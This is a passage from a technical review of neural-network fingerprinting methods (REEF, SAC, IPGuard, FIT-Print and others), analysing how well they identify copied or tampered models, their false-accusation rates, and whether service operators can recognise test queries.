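*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recognises descendants by comparing the activations inside two networks. The tester runs the same m texts through both and records the activations of one layer from each in tables X and Y, with one row per text and one column per neuron. The tables can have different numbers of columns, so the tester can still compare a pruned model that has fewer neurons.

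The measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (m − 1)²

HSIC is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic for how strongly two sets of measurements depend on each other, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Zhang and colleagues mainly use the version where K_X = XXᵀ, a table of similarities between texts in which each entry is the dot product of the activations for two texts. The matrix H subtracts the average from every row and column, and is unrelated to entropy.

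Let A = HK_XH and B = HK_YH be the two centred tables. Centring a second time changes nothing, so the trace equals the sum of the products of matching entries, and

CKA(X, Y) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between two similarity tables, each treated as a list of numbers. SAC also compares tables of similarities between inputs, but it builds them from the model's outputs and measures the average difference between corresponding entries.

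Suppose each network has a single neuron and the tester uses three texts. The source's activations are 1, 1 and −2, so it represents texts 1 and 2 identically. A copy with the neuron's sign flipped and its size doubled gives −2, −2 and 4. The product of the activations for any two texts is four times as large as in the source, and the CKA between the two networks is 1. An unrelated network that represents texts 1 and 3 identically gives 1, −2 and 1, and its CKA with the source is 0.25.

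That 0.25 is partly an effect of using so few texts. The table's diagonal compares each text with itself and is positive in any network. It makes up 10% of the entries with 10 texts and about 0.33% with 300. This may be one reason the scores of unrelated models fell as Zhang and colleagues added texts, before settling after 200 to 300.

Their theorem states that reordering the neurons or multiplying all activations by a positive number does not change CKA. The proof for reordering also covers every rotation and reflection, which leave SAC's cosines unchanged too. Adding the same vector to all activations does not change CKA either, because centring removes it. Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA.

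Someone who steals a network can reorder its neurons and rearrange the connecting weights to match, which leaves its outputs unchanged but defeats a direct comparison of weights. REEF scored 1.0000 in every reordering test, as the theorem requires. Another method, based on logits, scored 0.0000, which is odd because reordering that preserves the outputs should not affect a comparison of them.

### Fine-tuned, pruned and merged models

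Zhang and colleagues used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and mostly took activations from layer 18. Models derived from Llama-2-7b had an average similarity to it of 0.96 across layers, while unrelated models had 0.24. The table compares REEF with the logits method and with ICS, which uses combinations of weights designed to withstand shuffling.

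| Suspect model | REEF | ICS | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on up to 1.8 billion tokens (three models) | 0.995–0.999 | 0.995–0.999 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned on 13 billion tokens | 0.997 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens | 0.996 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Pruned by removing whole parts (six models) | 0.928–0.999 | 0.35–0.61 | 1.00 |
| Pruned by removing single weights (three models) | 0.999 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
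| Merged by combining weights (three parents) | 0.937–0.964 | 0.999 | 0.99–1.00 |

The result for 700 billion tokens is the most impressive, because that is about a third of the amount of data originally used to train Llama-2-7b. REEF also recognised models that had up to 90% of their parameters removed and were not retrained, but those models predicted text so badly that a thief would have little use for them.

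Zhang and colleagues considered a thief who knows the method and adds a loss term during training to push the copy's activations away from the source model's. In their tests, the added term ruined the copy's ability to write.

REEF needs the activations of both models. An auditor can obtain them when the suspect's weights are public, but not from a rival's online service. The plant-disease company could use REEF only if a court or the rival gave it access to the suspect model's activations.

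### High scores between models that are not copies

Tests on another kind of merging produced similarities within the gap between 0.24 and 0.96. FuseLLM-7b combines Llama-2-7b, OpenLLaMA-2-7b and MPT-7b by training on their probabilities. REEF gave it similarities of 0.9996, 0.67 and 0.62 to these parents, respectively, and Zhang and colleagues count all three as identified.

But CKA is the cosine of an angle, and angles between lists of numbers obey the triangle inequality. A score of 0.9996 means that FuseLLM's table is about 1.6 degrees from Llama-2's. OpenLLaMA's table is about 48 degrees from FuseLLM's. If all the scores come from the same texts and layers, OpenLLaMA's table must be between 46 and 50 degrees from Llama-2's, which gives the two models a CKA between 0.65 and 0.69. By the same calculation, Llama-2 and MPT have a CKA of about 0.60 to 0.64.

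Different organisations trained those networks separately. The scores of 0.67 and 0.62 are roughly what Llama-2 itself would have received, so they are not evidence that REEF detected the merging. Unrelated models can therefore score far above the average of 0.24, and an owner who set her threshold at 0.5 would accuse the makers of both OpenLLaMA-2 and MPT. However, Zhang and colleagues report low similarity between Llama-2-7b and an earlier OpenLLaMA model, so the high scores may depend on the particular pair.

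Their scores for a second merged model, FuseChat, cannot resolve the question because they appear to be a copying error. The three values, 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991, are the same as the scores of three pruned models elsewhere in the same table, in the same order. The claim that only REEF identifies the parents of FuseChat depends on these values.

The choice of texts also affects the gap between the scores of copies and unrelated models. The gap was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. If copies score close to 1 on ToxiGen, typical unrelated models score about 0.5 on it.

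Models from one family are even harder to tell apart. In the test of merged weights, the merged model had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 to each of its three parents in a direct comparison. The parents' similarity to one another must therefore be at least 0.995, as would be expected of models fine-tuned from one base. REEF's scores above 0.93 show that the merged model belongs to the family, but a sibling that contributed nothing to the merge could score as high.

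### A benchmark for families of models

Shao and colleagues built the LeaFBench benchmark to test whether fingerprints can detect that one model derives from another. It contains 149 versions of models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families. Thirteen of them, including both base models and versions trained to follow instructions, also serve as source models. Pairing each source with all 149 versions as suspects gives 1,937 pairs. A pair counts as copying only if the suspect derives from that particular source.

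Under this definition, an instruction-following model derives from its base, but not the reverse. CKA is the same whichever model is treated as the original, so no threshold can classify both cases correctly. An owner who uses REEF needs other evidence, such as release dates, to establish which model came first.

LeaFBench covers changes that Zhang and colleagues did not test, including distillation and fine-tuning through small added components. It also covers hidden system prompts, different sampling settings, and services that look up documents before answering. These last three leave the weights unchanged, so an auditor with access to the weights can avoid them by running the bare model. LeaFBench does not include pruning, where REEF had one of its strongest results. Shao and colleagues evaluate eight methods, including REEF but not ESF or RESF, which were designed to detect tampering.

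Some recent work uses sensitivity to recognise related models when an auditor can only query the suspect. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, estimate gradients from a model's answers, without access to its weights. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) introduces BReF, which records how a perturbation changes the probabilities a model gives to four possible answers. BReF uses the size of the change to choose questions for the fingerprint and its direction to measure how similar two models are. The auditor needs those four probabilities, or enough repeated answers to estimate them, but not the model's activations.

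## The risk of accusing the owner of an unrelated model

The plant-disease company's fingerprint could match a rival's service even if the rival trained its own network, because two networks with no common history can agree on any set of inputs. A cloud customer who tests for tampering rarely risks a false accusation, because an intact network on a deterministic system always returns the recorded answers.

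### Why unrelated models resemble each other

Developers often train on the same public images, and a blurry or mislabelled image can mislead any competent network in the same way. Networks with the same architecture also tend to draw similar boundaries. Xu, Wang and colleagues measured both effects in *United We Stand, Divided We Fall* (NeurIPS 2024). They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 as the source model, plus 50 unrelated networks that shared its architecture, its training data, both or neither. The unrelated networks gave IPGuard's expected label on 63.1% of inputs if they shared both, 49.7% if they shared only the architecture, 45.4% if they shared only the data, and 35.7% if they shared neither.

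Shared data causes even more trouble for dataset inference, a method that looks for signs that a suspect model has learned from the owner's training set. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the method's scores for unrelated CIFAR-10 networks and for copies. The highest score among the unrelated networks was 90.0 and the lowest among the copies was 72.8, so no threshold could have separated the two groups.

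A third cause of similarity is a shared starting point. Many developers download a public network and fine-tune it for their own task. If the company and its rival both started from the same one, their networks have similar internal features and perhaps nearly identical early layers, even though neither used the other's work. The same problem arises with language models from one family.

### Why a looser threshold flags more innocent models

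An owner who wants to catch heavily modified copies has to accept weaker matches, which unrelated models also produce. The table gives average results from Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. The universal perturbation fingerprint adds specially designed noise to ordinary images. Adversarial trajectories are the team's own method, for which the figures count whole chains of images instead of single ones.

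| Suspect model | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | Universal perturbations | Adversarial trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, last layer fine-tuned | 97.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Copy, last layer reset and all layers retrained | 62.1% | 66.3% | 71.9% | 76.3% |
| Copy, 80% pruned | 58.7% | 62.8% | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| Copy, adversarially trained (budget 0.01) | 16.2% | 15.8% | 34.8% | 61.2% |
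| Unrelated, same architecture and data | 63.1% | 56.1% | 41.2% | 14.3% |
| Unrelated, different architecture and data | 35.7% | 21.9% | 31.3% | 11.6% |

With IPGuard, a threshold of 90% catches the lightly fine-tuned copy and does not flag the unrelated networks. Lowering it to 60% catches the fully retrained copy but also flags a typical unrelated network with the same architecture and data. To catch the adversarially trained copy, the owner would have to lower the threshold to about 16%, and she would then also accuse the owners of nearly all unrelated networks.

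SAC faces the same trade-off. In the tests for *FIT-Print*, a looser threshold might have caught the transferred copies that SAC missed, but it could only have added to the false accusations. This is because unrelated models were, on average, only slightly farther from the source than copies were. The average distances were 0.080 for unrelated models and 0.079 for copies among classifiers of dog breeds, and 0.094 and 0.081 among classifiers of flowers.

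The 144 independent suspects in those tests come from comparing each of four source models with 36 networks derived from the other three. They provide less evidence than 144 unrelated suspects would, because if two of the source models happen to resemble each other, many of their derivatives probably will too.

### What twenty unflagged models establish

Suppose a fingerprint flags none of the 20 unrelated models, five in each of four architectures, that Guan and colleagues trained. If the true false-positive rate is p and the models are independent, the chance of this result is

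(1 − p)²⁰

which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So even if the method wrongly flagged almost 14% of all unrelated models, a test on 20 of them would flag none 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, a test that flags none of the 20 therefore rules out only rates above 14%. The same calculation gives the following limits for other numbers of models.

| Unrelated models tested, none flagged | Highest false-positive rate not ruled out |
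|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row matters because the 20 models are not a random sample of what competitors might build. If false matches depended entirely on architecture, five training runs of one architecture would be no more informative than one, and the 20 models would count as only four cases.

An AUC of 1.00 is even weaker evidence, because a researcher can find the threshold that perfectly separates copied from unrelated models only after seeing all the scores, and an owner has to set hers beforehand. SAC-JC apparently made two false accusations among 20 unrelated emotion classifiers, which by the same kind of calculation is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

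A small test set also makes it hard to verify a low false-positive rate. Xu and colleagues report the share of copies caught at a 1% false-positive rate, but they have only 50 unrelated CIFAR-10 networks, so flagging even one would give a rate of 2%. The threshold must therefore flag none of them, and that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%.

These rates matter most to an owner who tests many models. Suppose the company tests 200 plant-disease services, two of which run copies of its network. A fingerprint that catches every copy and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models would lead to two correct accusations and about ten false ones, or about 28 false ones if the rate were 14%. The company would have a much better case if it tested only one service that it had other reasons to suspect.

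### How the choice of reference models moves the threshold

The choice of d, the largest distance at which SAC still flags a suspect, can decide the verdict. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to set a threshold for the share of matching answers, and calculated all three for conferrable examples on CIFAR-10:

- **The highest match among unrelated models** gave a threshold of 28.0%.
- **The lowest match among extracted copies** gave 87.0%.
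- **The average of the two** gave 57.5%.

A suspect model that matched on half the inputs would count as a copy under the first rule but not under the other two. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed rule the most sensible in practice. Guan and colleagues' original suggestion for d resembles the mixed rule, but the smallest-distance rule they adopted in 2024 corresponds to the first, which classifies suspects as copies most readily.

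Under that first rule, an owner who uses four reference models has a one-in-five chance of accusing another unrelated model from the same population. With n reference models, the chance is 1/(n + 1), so the owner would need 99 to reduce it to 1%.

The owner also needs the right kind of reference models. In the CIFAR-10 tests above, an IPGuard owner whose reference models all differed from hers in architecture and data might set her threshold near 36%, and would then accuse the typical developer who used the same architecture and data as she did. If she included reference models with her architecture and data, her threshold would rise to about 63%, and many retrained and pruned copies would go undetected.

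When choosing training snapshots for LiteGuard, Yang and colleagues leave out the earliest ones, whose outputs are almost random, and note that the last ones resemble the finished network. Snapshots give the fingerprint more varied examples to learn from, but an owner cannot use them in place of separate models to estimate her false-positive rate, because all the snapshots from one run have the same architecture, data and starting weights.

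*FIT-Print* calculates its threshold instead of measuring it. The owner picks a pattern of 256 bits in advance, such as a small logo, and alters images until the source model's answers reproduce it. If each bit from an unrelated model were a coin toss, about 128 would be wrong. The threshold allows at most 80 errors, a result that coin tosses would produce less than once in a billion tries. This calculation only holds if the bits are independent and evenly split. An unrelated model that returned the same bit almost every time would match any pattern made mostly of that bit. In tests, the method flagged none of the 144 unrelated models.

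### Methods that aim for fewer false matches

Making a fingerprint more robust can make it less distinctive. *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines the two properties in a uniqueness score, which is the share of labels that match on copies minus the share that match on an unrelated model.

Characteristic examples are inputs that start as random pixels. The owner adjusts the pixels until the source model gives each input a chosen label, such as "strawberry". To keep the labels from changing when the model is pruned, she can add random noise to the weights while she adjusts the pixels. She can also filter out coarse patterns in the images, because different networks tend to respond to those in the same way. The experiments used a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet as the source model and VGG-19, a slightly deeper network of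 the same design, as the unrelated model.

| Inputs | Match on VGG-19 | Match on copies pruned by 40% | Score | Match on copies pruned by 80% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 47% | 60% | +13 | 25% | −22 |
| Little noise | 60% | 90% | +30 | 60% | 0 |
| Much noise | 95% | 99% | +4 | 98% | +3 |
| Little noise, filtered | 24% | 89% | +65 | 56% | +32 |
| Much noise, filtered | 98% | 100% | +2 | 100% | +2 |

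With a lot of noise, the inputs recognised nearly every pruned copy, but they also matched VGG-19, an unrelated network. Filtering helped considerably, but only when the noise was small. The score is useful for comparing inputs, but it is not an error rate. A score of 25 can mean 100% for copies and 75% for unrelated models, or 30% and 5%. Whether a threshold separates copies from unrelated models depends on how much individual models vary, which can't be measured with a single unrelated network. The work predates SAC, so it doesn't compare the two methods.

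Xu and colleagues see a weakness in fingerprints made of separate points, because two unrelated networks can have similar boundaries in a few places. To address this, the owner builds adversarial trajectories, which are chains of images. Each chain starts from an ordinary photograph and moves towards another class in steps that shrink near the boundary. It continues the same distance beyond the boundary, then moves towards a third class, and so on. A chain matches if the suspect model gives the same label as the source model for more than half of the images.

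On CIFAR-10, at most 14.3% of chains matched on any kind of unrelated network, while at least 61.2% matched on every kind of copy. At a nominal 1% false-positive rate, the method caught all the copies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 88% of them on ImageNet. The next best method, universal perturbations, caught 76%, 77% and 46%, and IPGuard caught between 27% and 43%. Chains that crossed only one boundary did much worse, which supports the argument that a fingerprint should sample many boundaries.

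However, the images in a chain are not independent evidence. Unrelated networks with the same architecture and data agreed with the source on about 29% of images. If a chain had 20 images that matched independently at this rate, about 1% of chains would match, not 14.3%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each chain has about 40 images, so 100 chains take about 4,000 queries, far more than the methods it outperformed. Xu and colleagues cite SAC but did not test it. Their main comparison also leaves out extracted copies, which SAC was designed to catch. In separate extraction tests, the chains' F1 score fell to 0.58 on ImageNet when the copier had no data of its own and saw only labels.

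In *Boosting the Uniqueness of Neural Networks Fingerprints with Informative Triggers*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider an owner who must pick one model out of many with few queries. They argue that researchers usually evaluate robustness and neglect this task. They choose inputs, or triggers, by how much information each one adds to what the others have already revealed. Suppose there are eight candidate models and the first input divides them into two groups of four, which gives one bit of information. A second input that produces the same two groups adds nothing, however robust it is, whereas one that splits each group in half adds another bit. Zhang and colleagues choose inputs greedily, one at a time, and derive a necessary condition on the number of inputs. They say this selection method can be added to existing fingerprints. An owner would have to adapt it for SAC, because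 SAC's evidence comes from pairs of answers.

AnaFP uses an inequality to set how far beyond the decision boundary to place an input. The lower limit protects against missed copies, and the upper limit protects against false matches. Yang and colleagues found that the strictest estimates often leave no distance that satisfies both limits, so they replace the extreme values in their pools of models with less extreme ones.

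Suppose, for example, that the lower limit is 1.5 and the upper limit is half the smallest margin by which unrelated models favour an image's original label. If the ten unrelated models in the pool have margins of 2, 4 and higher, the upper limit is 1, which is below the lower limit, so the owner can't use the image. If she ignores the lowest margin, the upper limit rises to 2 and she can use it. But the inequality no longer protects the model she ignored, or any competitor's model like it, from being mistaken for a copy. She still has to measure how large that risk is. Yang and colleagues compared AnaFP with other fingerprints based on adversarial examples, but not with SAC.

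### Accusers who cheat

Liu and colleagues found that a dishonest model owner can prepare evidence that also matches models she has never seen. They surveyed 16 ownership schemes (11 watermarks and five fingerprints) and tested four watermarks and two fingerprints, conferrable examples and dataset inference. False claims succeeded against all six under the mixed threshold, including claims against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service.

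SAC was not in that study, but *FIT-Print* reports a false-claim test against it. The manipulated inputs reduced the average distance of unrelated models only from 0.080 to 0.078 for dogs and from 0.094 to 0.092 for flowers. The paper counts this as a successful attack, but such small changes are better evidence that SAC separated these models poorly to begin with.

Both papers assume that an owner registers her model and her evidence with a trusted third party, which dates the record. The date prevents an accuser from tailoring evidence to a model that somebody has already registered. It does not help against evidence that works on almost any model, so Liu and colleagues discuss further safeguards:

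- **The judge tests the evidence** on networks that the judge trained independently, and rejects it if they look stolen too. An accuser who can query those networks repeatedly might learn to get round the check, so the judge should limit the number of claims or charge for them.
- **The judge generates the inputs**, which for most fingerprints can wait until a dispute arises. This does not work for dataset inference, because the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.
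- **The accuser proves cryptographically** that she followed the procedure. The proof would have to cover the training of her model, which makes it extremely expensive.
- **Honest developers use adversarial training.** In one CIFAR-10 test this cut the false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, but accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%.

The second safeguard would suit SAC-m and SAC-JC well. A judge could draw ordinary images at random and mix or compress them in seconds, so the accuser would have no control over the inputs. SAC-w would be harder to supervise because its inputs depend on surrogate models and the owner's labelled data.

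### What a match can support

If the company has measured how rarely unrelated models match, a match is evidence that the two networks are related, but it does not show which came first. SAC's distance, like CKA, is the same in both directions, so the rival could run the same inputs and use the same number to accuse the company. Both networks might also derive from a third one that anyone can download.

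Registration dates help show which network came first, and the procedure in *FIT-Print* rejects a claim unless the accuser registered first. But a thief who registers a stolen network before its owner does would have the earlier date. Training logs, saved snapshots and records of who had access to the weights would be better evidence of who made the network.

Comparing outputs also cannot show whether the rival had permission to use the model. The company may have published an early version under a licence that allows commercial use, or sold the network to a partner who legally passed it on. A court would have to settle that from contracts. *FIT-Print* notes that there are still no mature legal provisions for the third-party verifier its procedure relies on.

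## Why a more sensitive input is easier to recognise

A test of a cloud service is informative only if the provider handles it like any other query. In 2019, He and colleagues required test inputs to be "hard to spot", meaning that they look natural enough to hide whether a customer is using the service or checking it. *VerIDeep* adds that a random or weird input would not work, because the provider would notice it. If the provider can tell tests from ordinary queries, it can give the tests different answers from those other customers receive.

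### Evidence from appearance

He and colleagues relied on a limit on how far each image could change to keep the tests inconspicuous. They printed the originals beside the altered versions and concluded that an attacker could hardly tell which images were tests. In *VerIDeep*, they also compared a sensitive sample with rotated, distorted and noisy versions of the same face, and judged the sensitive sample the closest to the original.

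Five years later, the evidence for IBSF was of the same kind. Bai and colleagues limited the total change to the pixels and showed the resulting images, which they call almost indistinguishable from the source images. They found the changes in PublicCheck's images much more noticeable, and give the example of a wolf with a distorted eye.

Wang and colleagues, who developed PublicCheck, had reached the opposite conclusion. About 25% of their own candidate images passed their filter for visual similarity, compared with only 1% of sensitive samples. They say sensitive samples do not look smooth to a person, even though the pixels change very little.

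The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Bai and colleagues limited the size of the pixel changes, while Wang and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares images using a trained network's internal features. An image passed Wang and colleagues' filter only if its distance to each of about ten reference photographs of its class was smaller than the average distance between those photographs. Many ordinary photographs might fail this test, so the 1% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of them would pass.

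Test inputs that look natural may still be recognisable, because they can differ from ordinary inputs in any quantity a computer can calculate, including the network's own response. He and colleagues described even the brightened samples for the single-layer face recogniser as very similar to natural images. A person would accept a slightly bright photograph as natural, but the number of pixels at the maximum of 255 would differ between a large set of these samples and a large set of ordinary images.

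Two pictures can look identical even though one lies beside a decision boundary and the other lies well inside a class. The one beside the boundary is more sensitive, and limits on pixel changes cannot remove this difference because the owner is trying to create it.

### The theorem and its proof

Hoque and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Let s(x) be the flip rate of an input x over a stated collection of modified models. Let F be the distribution of test inputs and G the distribution of ordinary ones. The excess sensitivity is the difference between their expected flip rates:

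Δ = E_F[s(x)] − E_G[s(x)]

The theorem relates Δ to two measures of how different the inputs are. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap, over all possible sets of inputs, between the probability that a test input falls in the set and the probability that an ordinary one does. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Balanced accuracy, BA, describes a rule for telling the two kinds apart. It is the average of the share of test inputs that the rule recognises and the share of ordinary inputs that it correctly lets pass, so guessing scores 50%. For any collection of modified models,

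TV ≥ |Δ| and best possible BA ≥ (1 + |Δ|) / 2

The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any function h whose values lie between 0 and 1. The gap between its averages under F and G is largest when h is 1 wherever test inputs are the more likely kind and 0 everywhere else. The gap then equals TV, so it can never exceed TV.
2. The flip rate s is a probability and therefore lies between 0 and 1. Using it as h gives |Δ| ≤ TV.
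3. A rule that flags the inputs in a set A has a balanced accuracy of [F(A) + 1 − G(A)] / 2. For the best choice of A, F(A) − G(A) equals TV. The best balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + TV) / 2, which is at least (1 + |Δ|) / 2.

SDBF's inputs changed label 49.4% of the time and ordinary images 7.1% of the time, an excess of 0.423. The best rule for telling the two apart therefore has a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + 0.423) / 2, or 71.1%. For the 2019 method, the excess is 0.059, which guarantees only 52.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

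These figures average over six kinds of modification. But the theorem holds for any collection of modified models, including backdoored models alone, where the excess is larger. The last column below applies the formula to the backdoored models.

| Inputs | Excess, all modifications | Guaranteed balanced accuracy | Excess, backdoors only | Guaranteed balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 0.423 | 71.1% | 0.730 | 86.5% |
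| IBSF | 0.387 | 69.3% | 0.698 | 84.9% |
| PublicCheck | 0.223 | 61.1% | 0.433 | 71.7% |
| MiSentry | 0.137 | 56.9% | 0.323 | 66.1% |
| Sensitive samples (2019) | 0.059 | 52.9% | 0.242 | 62.1% |

If even one kind of modification affects the test inputs much more than ordinary inputs, the two can be told apart, however small the average excess across modifications. The 2019 method has a large excess for backdoors, but slightly negative values for four of the six modifications lower its average.

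Balanced accuracy gives test inputs and ordinary inputs equal weight, but tests make up a tiny share of real traffic. Even at a balanced accuracy of 71.1%, most of the queries a provider suspected could be ordinary ones.

The theorem also limits what a well-hidden test can achieve. Suppose a customer wants no rule to exceed a balanced accuracy of 55% in recognising her inputs. Their excess can then be at most 0.10. If ordinary images change label 7.1% of the time, hers can do so at most 17.1% of the time. She therefore needs at least 16 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a change, compared with 41 ordinary images. If she lowers the accuracy limit to 51%, she needs at least 32. These counts assume that the label changes are independent. The accuracy limit applies to each input separately, and a batch of test inputs can be easier to recognise than any one of them.

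In Hoque and colleagues' experiments, all five methods lost their advantage over ordinary inputs when the provider knew the method and looked for test queries.

### What concealment costs

MiSentry already provides some concealment by keeping the prediction's entropy within a set range. Hoque and colleagues narrowed this range for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and measured the flip rate on 30 modified models.

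| Permitted entropy, as percentiles of ordinary inputs | Flip rate | Share of test inputs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 26.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 to 90 (MiSentry's default) | 24.0% | 91.0% |
| 40 to 60 | 17.6% | 72.4% |

With the narrowest range, an owner would need 16 inputs instead of 10 for a 95% chance of at least one changed label, if the provider recognised none of them. If recognised inputs reveal nothing, and recognition is independent of label changes, the share of inputs that still expose a modification rises from 1.3% to 4.9% as the range narrows. The gain in concealment therefore outweighed the loss of sensitivity, but ordinary images, with an average flip rate of about 7% across all the networks in the study, would probably still have exposed more modifications.

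Hoque and colleagues then designed a stricter method, MAZE. It requires a test input to resemble ordinary inputs in the network's internal features as well as in its outputs. The top class must also lead by a wider margin than in the least clear-cut tenth of ordinary inputs, which rules out many of the borderline images whose labels change most easily. MAZE failed to find an acceptable alteration for 26.2% of its images and left those unchanged. The images it altered had a flip rate of 7.19%, compared with 7.095% for ordinary images. An owner would need 41 images of either kind to have a 95% chance of seeing a label change, so there is little reason to run the optimisation.

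She would not hide the altered images well by doing this, either. The provider still recognised 76.4% of them on average, while wrongly suspecting 5.2% of ordinary images, giving a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. An excess of 0.1 percentage points, however, guarantees a balanced accuracy only barely above 50%.

MAZE's result is consistent with the theorem, as Hoque and colleagues say, but the theorem does not imply it. At a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the theorem allows an excess of up to 71 percentage points. MAZE lost its sensitivity because of the constraints its designers chose, and another design might keep more of it at the same level of concealment. The theorem does rule out inputs that are both much more sensitive than ordinary ones and impossible to tell apart from them.

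### The limits that Hoque and colleagues state

They call the theorem a floor on distinguishability. The 2019 method has the smallest excess of the five, yet its inputs were among the easiest to recognise, so they infer that much of the difference comes from traces left by the procedure that makes the inputs. Designers might reduce these traces with a better procedure, but they can't avoid the distinguishability that comes from sensitivity.

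They also say that their findings do not show that every form of black-box verification is insecure. The loss of efficiency depends on how well the provider recognises the tests. In the least effective preparation they tested, the provider had prepared for MiSentry but the owner used PublicCheck. She needed 66 queries for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels, and would have needed 221 with ordinary images. Keeping her choice of method secret therefore helps an owner, but she can't rely on this, because preparation for one method often worked against similar ones.

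Their conclusions cover only the methods, networks, datasets and modifications they tested, and close variants of those methods. The experiments also left out the timing of queries and the sending account's history. A real provider could use both, so the experiments may understate the problem.

### Whether the argument extends to sample correlation

Developers of copy-detection methods also worry that a thief will recognise their test inputs. Yang and Lai (2023) object that a thief can easily spot and reject the adversarial or noisy images used in earlier fingerprints, and they propose natural-looking images from a generative network instead. For image generators, *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) still lists keeping test queries inconspicuous as a practical challenge. It uses natural prompts and only 16 queries, which the owner can spread over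 time.

The theorem does not apply directly to SAC, because it concerns flip rates and SAC does not try to raise them. Hoque and colleagues measured flip rates and recognition for tampering-detection methods but did not test SAC, so we can't tell from their figures how easily a service could recognise SAC's inputs.

The proof generalises more easily than the figures, because its first step works for any function with values between 0 and 1. The following extension is not in the paper. Let u(x) be the probability that a random unrelated model labels x differently from the source model. An owner who wants to avoid false accusations looks for inputs with a high u. Suppose unrelated models disagree with the source on 18% of ordinary images and on 60% of the owner's test images. The difference is 0.42, so the best rule for telling the two sets of images apart has a balanced accuracy of at least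 71%. Inputs that distinguish copies from unrelated models better than ordinary images do must therefore differ statistically from ordinary images. This holds even if the owner picks unaltered photographs, since the proof does not assume that the inputs were altered.

A large statistical difference between test images and ordinary images does not always give the operator of a suspect service a practical way to recognise the test images. SAC-w, which uses only images that the source model misclassifies, is an extreme example. If the source model misclassifies 13% of ordinary images, the total variation distance between test and ordinary images is at least 0.87, and the best possible balanced accuracy in telling them apart is at least 93.5%. Flagging every misclassified image would achieve 93.5%, but the operator would have to know which of the service's answers are wrong, and anyone who could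 do that reliably could use the knowledge to improve the classifier.

The mixed images of SAC-m don't even meet the 2019 requirement. People seldom upload a photograph with a patch of another pasted into it, and a person would notice the join. SAC-JC's compressed photographs are more ordinary, as Guan and colleagues argue, but heavily compressed ones will stand out statistically if the service's users normally upload lightly compressed pictures. In face verification, the owner also has to submit each target photograph 50 times with different references, so the sequence of queries could look unusual even if every photograph looked normal.
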